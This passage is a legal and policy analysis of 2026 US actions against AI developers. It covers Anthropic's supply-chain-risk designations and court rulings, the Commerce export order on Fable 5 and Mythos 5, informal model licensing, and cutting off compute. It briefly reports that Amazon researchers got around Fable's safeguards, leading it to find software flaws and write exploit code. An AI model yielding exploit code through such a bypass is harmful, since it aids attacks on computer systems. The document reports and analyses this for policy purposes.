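Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the two announcements in March, and issued a final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks. A supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on particular terms.

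By then the government had dropped its most alarming claim, the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had answered with detailed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

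Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He had to send committees of Congress a discussion of the milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters did not include one. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, partly because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" and admitted that no statute authorised it.

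Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, though she held that the order was unlawful retaliation. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts by lawful means and choose another supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the FASCSA designation a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. Anthropic's rehearing request, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quotes the majority's definition as "arrange, operate, or control". Under this definition, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this a "certainty" rather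 than just a risk, and did not doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

Katsas accepted Lin's reading of section 3252 as reasonable. He thought that section's words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility in a way that "any person" and "manipulate" in the 2018 statute do not. This comparison is his best argument, because Congress could have reused the older wording in 2018 but chose different words.

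The two courts do conflict on the evidence. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He relied partly on tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. One of those users, the CDC, had been using the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions than the Pentagon's.

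Any AI developer able to train refusals into its commercial model could also train them into a military one, so Katsas's point about Anthropic was right but applies equally to its competitors. So does Rao's description of the technology as a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government could answer that a supplier that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to train in a refusal, but that makes the supplier's attitude the real criterion, and FASCSA doesn't mention attitude.

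The majority also accepted that a milder measure would not have been enough. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract without labeling the company a security threat. The judges thought that ending it for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion, according to the National Law Review. They let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have been slow and expensive.

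FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest. The majority held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough. Anthropic used that chance, and the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). According to the rehearing request, the judges also held that hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" the decision. The same court had refused to make that presumption five weeks earlier in the Hesai case.

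The urgency is also open to doubt, because Hegseth wanted the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. The government could have let Anthropic reply in writing during that time, even if it needed months to replace a dangerous product.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" out of context. The word ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. On that reading, "otherwise manipulate" means manipulation that is subversive or deceptive, and Anthropic's published limits are neither. If the phrase covered every deliberate design choice, the references to sabotage and malice would add almost nothing.

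Henderson also warned that any contractor enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds limits into its products.

Lawyers for contractors have since found other products that fit the majority's definition. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so could "deny" the government access. An app developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" the app. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, similarly criticizes the uncertainty for contractors. Under the majority's reading, the Secretary must still find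 that exclusion is necessary for national security, but the judges deferred so heavily to Hegseth on that finding that the requirement gives a supplier little protection.

Henderson's reading seems better to me than the majority's when judged by the purpose of the whole list, but Katsas better explains why Congress changed the wording.

The two can be consistent, because "any person" could be there just so that the law covers a bribed employee or a criminal hacker as well as a foreign state.

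The drafters could have prevented the dispute by saying whether the manipulation had to be secret. The distinction matters more for AI than for most products, because training a model means deliberately shaping its behaviour. Suppose Larkfield trains its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Under the majority's definition, Larkfield has manipulated its product, and a hostile official could cite the safeguard as grounds for excluding the product, even though another law might require that safeguard.

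A wide definition also makes the law easier to challenge. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued in an appeals court brief that the designation power lacks an intelligible principle. FASCSA would probably survive that challenge under the Supreme Court's current test because of the findings it requires, but the argument is stronger if nearly every supplier meets the definition.

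### Was it retaliation?

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

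Lin found plenty of evidence of retaliation. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the announcement, and Michael wrote his memo one business day after it. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. The government also changed its explanation during the case, from fear that Anthropic would shut Claude off during an operation to fear of a poisoned update.

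Katsas saw the conflict as a contract dispute because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a term that officials considered essential. Lin had also considered the continuing talks, but concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly make a deal.

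The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's public statement or to the failed contract negotiation, because 27 February was both the day after the statement and the deadline for accepting the contract. The breadth of the response is more revealing. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why a military supplier could not use Claude in its civilian business. Lin was reviewing those wider orders as well as a designation, whereas Katsas was reviewing only the FASCSA designation, which a contract dispute can explain more easily. Michael's remark about the press is still a problem for the government in Katsas's case, because Michael's memo supplied most of the stated reasons for the designation.

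Few companies will have evidence this strong, because a more careful official would have commissioned the risk assessment first and posted nothing online. Seventeen former national security officials described what happened as "conclusion first and justification later" in a brief reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If the order of events is the best evidence of a hidden motive, the law should require someone who is not negotiating with the company to complete a dated assessment before any announcement. This would make a pretext harder to construct, though it would not stop a determined official.

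### What the designations reached

Both designations concerned public procurement. They did not stop Anthropic from buying chips, renting cloud computing, raising private investment or selling to ordinary customers. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models was issued under export law.

The FASCSA designation removes Claude from Pentagon systems and stops contractors from using it "as part of the performance of" their Pentagon contracts. The National Law Review notes that this phrase is hard to apply in some cases, such as when a contractor's personnel software runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic to be safe. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that, under the section 3252 designation, contractors could still use Claude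 for other customers and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

Hegseth's announcement went much further, barring military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military, to choose between the Pentagon and renting computing power to Anthropic. An order about military purchasing could therefore have cut off Anthropic's access to compute.

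Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had asked what the measures meant for them. The government cited the company's growth as proof that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because most of that growth came after she had suspended the wider measures. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic could evidently grow while excluded from Pentagon work. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might not have survived.

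### Further review

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept because the majority's definition could apply to so many suppliers.

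Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

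For now, the FASCSA designation remains in force and the section 3252 designation does not. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, it could set aside the FASCSA designation without deciding why Hegseth acted. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but would have to use its ordinary contracting powers.

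## Can an agency use an older law to stop an AI model?

In practice, an agency can use an older law to stop an AI model for at least a few weeks, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. The department had no statute about AI models, so it used export law. Congress wrote that law for goods, software and technical information leaving the country, and the department applied it to models that customers reach over the internet. Anthropic obeyed within hours. The department withdrew its order before any court had ruled on it, and it is still unclear whether the department acted lawfully.

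### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards for public use. Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

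Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this account with Anthropic's, which is that the flaws were minor and the order was an overreaction.

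Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect at once. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic was still allowed to serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Six days later, four members of the House of Representatives, including later sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, wrote to Lutnick. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains their twelve questions, including when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the fault, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. Larkfield would want the same answers, but nothing in the public record showed a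 developer where to find them.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos and gave Anthropic's foreign staff access again. Fable stayed blocked, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if the government worried more about who was using a model than about what it could do.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a share of its computing power for government research. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

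### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The other is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting or transferring a controlled item when it answered a foreign user's question.

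The law already covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

| What Commerce might control | Who would lose access | How well export law fits |
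|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, since the weights stay on its servers | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Foreign users who get such answers | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because export law has not normally covered online software |

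The June letter covered even the last row, where the government's case is weakest. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software over the internet, without receiving the code or the technology behind it, is not an export. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Congress would have little need for that bill if Commerce already had the power, though legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

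Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which relies on distillation. If a foreign laboratory trained its own model on Fable's answers, access might eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can often reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

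The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation may now be much easier than reverse engineering. But Commerce could address that change by amending its definition of a release. Instead, it assumed the wider definition in a letter to one company.

Rozenshtein's theory about dangerous answers avoids this problem, since a user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify a narrower order, which Commerce could have issued, telling Anthropic to keep certain answers from foreigners. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not identify which controlled goods or software the answers would help anyone make.

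### Did the two powers fit?

The military-intelligence rule covers China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries. BIS may use it to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, given what the models can do, but knows of no precedent for turning it into a licence requirement for every foreigner. Such a requirement also covers people with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant. The government could answer that a Russian spy can open an account in Canada, and that Anthropic had just admitted it couldn't check its users. That is a fair reason for a broad order, but an order covering every foreigner is hard to describe as one for "specific exports".

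People also disagree about what makes a risk unacceptable. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. One lets a government restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. The other lets it restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic tested the exploit from Amazon's report on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. That defence works only under the first approach. Hoefer takes the second seriously because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But it would also let Commerce restrict almost any frontier model, and the department has not published which approach it uses.

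Section 4817 expressly mentions interim controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required", but the text on FindLaw allows them only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets up an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies, with a public comment period. The House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that the letter had needed no interagency review. According to S&P Global, he reasoned that the State, Defense and Energy departments have to review licence applications, but not the letters that impose a licence requirement. This is a good answer for the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS act by individual notice, but it doesn't settle whether anyone had properly identified the technology beforehand, which is the issue under section 4817. On a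 more natural reading of that section, an interim control fills the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule about it, so the identification still has to come first. The government might argue that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comment. Reuters' expert said that Commerce had never used the power before, so no earlier practice settles the matter.

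### Would a court have stopped it?

The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast importance, would give a challenger a decent argument. Commerce claimed a new power under a 2018 statute and used it on a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users. An order against one company for 18 days is much less significant than worldwide tariffs, but a judge would also consider the reach of Commerce's theory, which would let it require licences for foreign access to every online model. However, three justices have said they would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. A judge could well avoid the argument by using ordinary statutory interpretation to decide what "export" means.

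The free-speech argument dates from the 1990s, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fought export controls on encryption software and helped to establish that code is speech. EFF thinks controls on AI models raise the same concerns, particularly when officials apply them to one company without a clear standard. Hoefer, however, concludes from the same period that the government can control exports of intangible code. Both can be right, since the government may restrict protected speech if its reasons are good enough. The analogy to encryption is also imperfect, because those cases were about people who wanted to publish their code, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret. The better free-speech claim might therefore belong to users who want to read the model's answers.

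One user, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. The legal technology company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. It claimed, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The suit would have been hard to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. The company dropped the case once Fable came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

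Lawyers still disagree, and they have no ruling to guide them. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", which he did not say of the Pentagon's designation. But he doubted that it covered all remote use and wanted Congress to write proper standards. The Harvard essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a conversation with a model as a release of technology. Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the most direct case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that if officials think a bypass could give foreigners a cyber weapon, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

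This is sensible for the first few days of an emergency, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the legal question open. A developer whose main product is offline has strong reasons to negotiate and little to gain from a lawsuit that might take a year, so the next order could also end with new promises and no court ruling.

### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to rule out such a step. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help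 the government choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The June letter doesn't strictly contradict the order. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under that section, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already have by law. A lawyer at Larkfield could easily misread the order as a promise that no licence would ever be needed.

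OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government decides what a new model must satisfy, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and companies have seen from Anthropic's case what can happen if they don't cooperate. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, adds that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. It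 gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar.

The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that the letter was a separate response to a particular danger. Kessler told the House committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He expected more rules on model releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". OpenAI described its limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the government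 on a repeatable process. A company may also have its own good reasons for letting officials test a model that can break into computers.

Kessler weakened this answer at the same hearing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker ignores the order's pathway. If the penalty for leaving a voluntary scheme is an export ban, the scheme is barely voluntary. It might even treat developers worse than a licensing law, which would normally set out criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. OpenAI received only a request, and section 5 of the executive order gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

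### The other older powers

Export law was an obvious candidate for stopping an AI model well before 2026. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the statutes a president might use on AI without going to Congress. They thought further use of export rules was likely, and rated several other statutes.

| Power | What it allows | What it could do to Larkfield | Main difficulty |
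|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information from industry | Make it report its training runs and safety tests | Reports alone don't stop anything |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting defence contracts first and allocating resources | Make it serve the military first, or perhaps send its chips elsewhere | The order must promote national defence |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Subsidies and other incentives | Pay it, or a competitor, to build something safer | It can't forbid anything |
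| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking dealings with foreign interests in a declared emergency | Cut off foreign customers or investors | It needs a foreign threat and exempts "informational materials" |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing electronic devices in a national emergency | Possibly shut down its servers | It may not cover computers |
| Conditions on federal funding | Attaching rules to contracts, and perhaps grants | Require safety tests in return for the money | Larkfield can turn the money down |

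The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and Congress has since widened its definition of national defence to include emergencies such as pandemics and threats to critical infrastructure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on Title VII of the Act when it told the Commerce Department to make developers report on large training runs. Opponents objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious against a reporting rule. It would have more force against an order to switch a model off, since nearly everything in the Act is meant to get industry to produce more. When Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, he wanted to force the company to supply its model, not to withdraw it.

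According to the Harvard essay, emergency economic powers would have been an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export law, although they look broader. They cover any property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But Congress has barred the President from using them to control informational materials, which may well include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology doesn't fit either, because its purpose is to keep risky foreign products out of the United States. After the Supreme Court's tariff decision, courts are also likely to be sceptical of a president who claims an unexpected power under the emergency powers statute.

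Section 606(c) is the only entry in the table that might let a president physically shut down a domestic developer's machines, and Bullock and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be used. They concluded that existing laws could not provide a full system for licensing AI hardware, training and release. But an official who only wants to stop one model for a few weeks needs much less authority than a full licensing system would, and could choose whichever statute has the weakest safeguards. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply whatever authority the government uses, and the FRONTIER Act has an exclusivity clause aimed at the same problem.

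## How would a restricted developer lose access to compute?

A restricted developer would lose rented computing power within hours and new chips over months, but it could keep running the chips it owns until someone forced it to stop. US officials can do much of this to a Chinese developer, because export controls apply to advanced chips when they leave the country. They have much less power over an American developer, because the Entity List doesn't cover American companies and no statute clearly lets an official order Amazon to stop renting chips to Larkfield. Most of what is known about cutting off compute therefore comes from American efforts to keep chips from China.

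| Where the state acts | Who must act | What they need to know | How soon the developer feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Nvidia, server makers and resellers | Who will use the chips, and where | Months later, when it needs its next cluster |
| Chips it already owns | The developer | Only what the order says | At once if it obeys |
| Rented capacity | The cloud company | Which accounts belong to the developer and its affiliates | Within hours |
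| Sites and power | Permit authorities, grid operators and electricity companies | Who will use the building | Years for a new site, seconds for a running one |

### Chips and the buildings that hold them

A ban on sales works slowly and can't undo past sales. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) call export controls on chips blunt for this reason. Once a chip is abroad, the exporting state can't take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

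To keep Larkfield from using its own chips in Texas, the government would have to order the company to stop and then check that it had. Belfield suggests anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and describes a test in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets. But a late response proves little about a company like Larkfield, whose chips are also busy serving customers.

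Officials could also refuse a permit or a grid connection. That can delay a new data centre for years but doesn't affect one that is already running, and switching off the electricity there would disrupt every company with servers in the building. A law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 also limits the federal government's ability to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted, and lets applicants sue if they think discriminatory policies are delaying them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Regulators will require new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity or to build their own supply, as Neenan reported in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026). If a data centre runs on its own gas turbines, officials can't cut its power by giving orders to an electricity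 company.

### Know your customer

A cloud company can quickly close a restricted developer's account, but only if it knows the account belongs to that developer. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed adapting the know-your-customer rules that banks follow for cloud companies.

The trigger would be the total number of operations a customer uses. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate operations from their invoices. At the speeds used earlier, an H100 performs about 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If Larkfield rents 40,000 of them from one provider, that provider can work out from the contract that Larkfield will pass 10²⁶ operations after about 97 days. If Larkfield splits the same work evenly among four providers, each sees only a quarter of it and can't tell when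 the total reaches the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information with each other and the government, and ask officials to explain how providers can do so without breaking competition law.

Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records. The Commerce Department proposed detailed requirements of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024. US cloud companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it connected from.

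The provider would then report certain customers to the government. Egan and Heim propose that officials describe the "high-risk" profiles in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a simpler test, under which the Commerce Department was to require reports on foreign customers who train highly capable models. Under the department's proposal, a provider would have had 15 days to report such a training run.

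The last step is suspension, in which the government could tell providers to refuse a particular customer. Egan and Heim suggest export rules that bar companies on the Entity List from renting more than the threshold amount of compute, though these companies could still rent less. They oppose a complete ban on cloud access for China because it would push Chinese developers towards chips and data centres that the United States cannot see or switch off.

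This division of work suits what a provider can observe. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model without reading the customer's data. It could not check which data the customer trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. So a provider can enforce an order that names Larkfield or caps the number of computing operations, but it can't judge whether Larkfield's model is dangerous. If the law made providers liable for that judgment, they would probably drop any customer they were unsure about, as cautious banks do.

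President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised its proposal. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to American customers, the version that would matter for Larkfield. An export rule on data centres abroad has since reintroduced customer checks.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies had been renting access abroad, including in parts of Southeast Asia, to chips that nobody could legally sell them, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS says an older rule already required a licence if the Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about past arrangements contestable. Even on BIS's reading, the older rule might not cover a company that rented 40 per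 cent of a very large data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work as a single system count as one.

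The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singapore firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the supplier still needs a licence, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects the supplier to collect records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns those customers. Katten says that if a data centre won't answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping anything. Either way, a Malaysian data centre that keeps its customers secret will struggle to buy more Nvidia chips.

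The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer", even if the chip doesn't move. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can also tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence, as it seems to have done with Anthropic.

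BIS's power to do all this is doubtful. It previously advised that remote use, including the use of rented computing capacity, is not an export. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed the extra authority. The rule's legal basis is strongest for new shipments, since export law has long restricted goods according to how the buyer will use them, and weakest where the rule treats a new rental contract in Malaysia as a transfer of chips that stay where they are. BIS answers that the control is "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a fair policy argument but doesn't show that Congress authorised it.

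### A cap for every country

The same rule formally withdrew the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. That rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 close allies and for small orders. Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million units of processing performance up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Selected data-centre companies could have applied to exceed this cap. Countries under a US arms embargo would have received almost nothing.

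Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that date, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Withdrawing the rule also removed the export control list's only entry for AI model weights, which had been Commerce's clearest legal basis for an order about a model.

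The caps avoided one kind of arbitrary choice, because no official had to single out a company. But they applied to whole countries, so a Polish hospital would have drawn on the same quota as a Polish company that resold chips to China. The caps were also high relative to what a single training run requires. A country that put all 50,000 chips into one cluster could have reached 10²⁶ operations in 78 days.

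The November rule replaces the worldwide system with a licence requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. A Brazilian developer now has to wait for a licence even if it has done nothing wrong. Companies in these countries with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

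### The bills in Congress

Three bills on chip exports are close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (4 December 2026) that congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in individual licences. As introduced in the House, it would make Commerce notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip sales to countries such as China, and Congress could block a sale by joint resolution. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
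- The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate some exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML.

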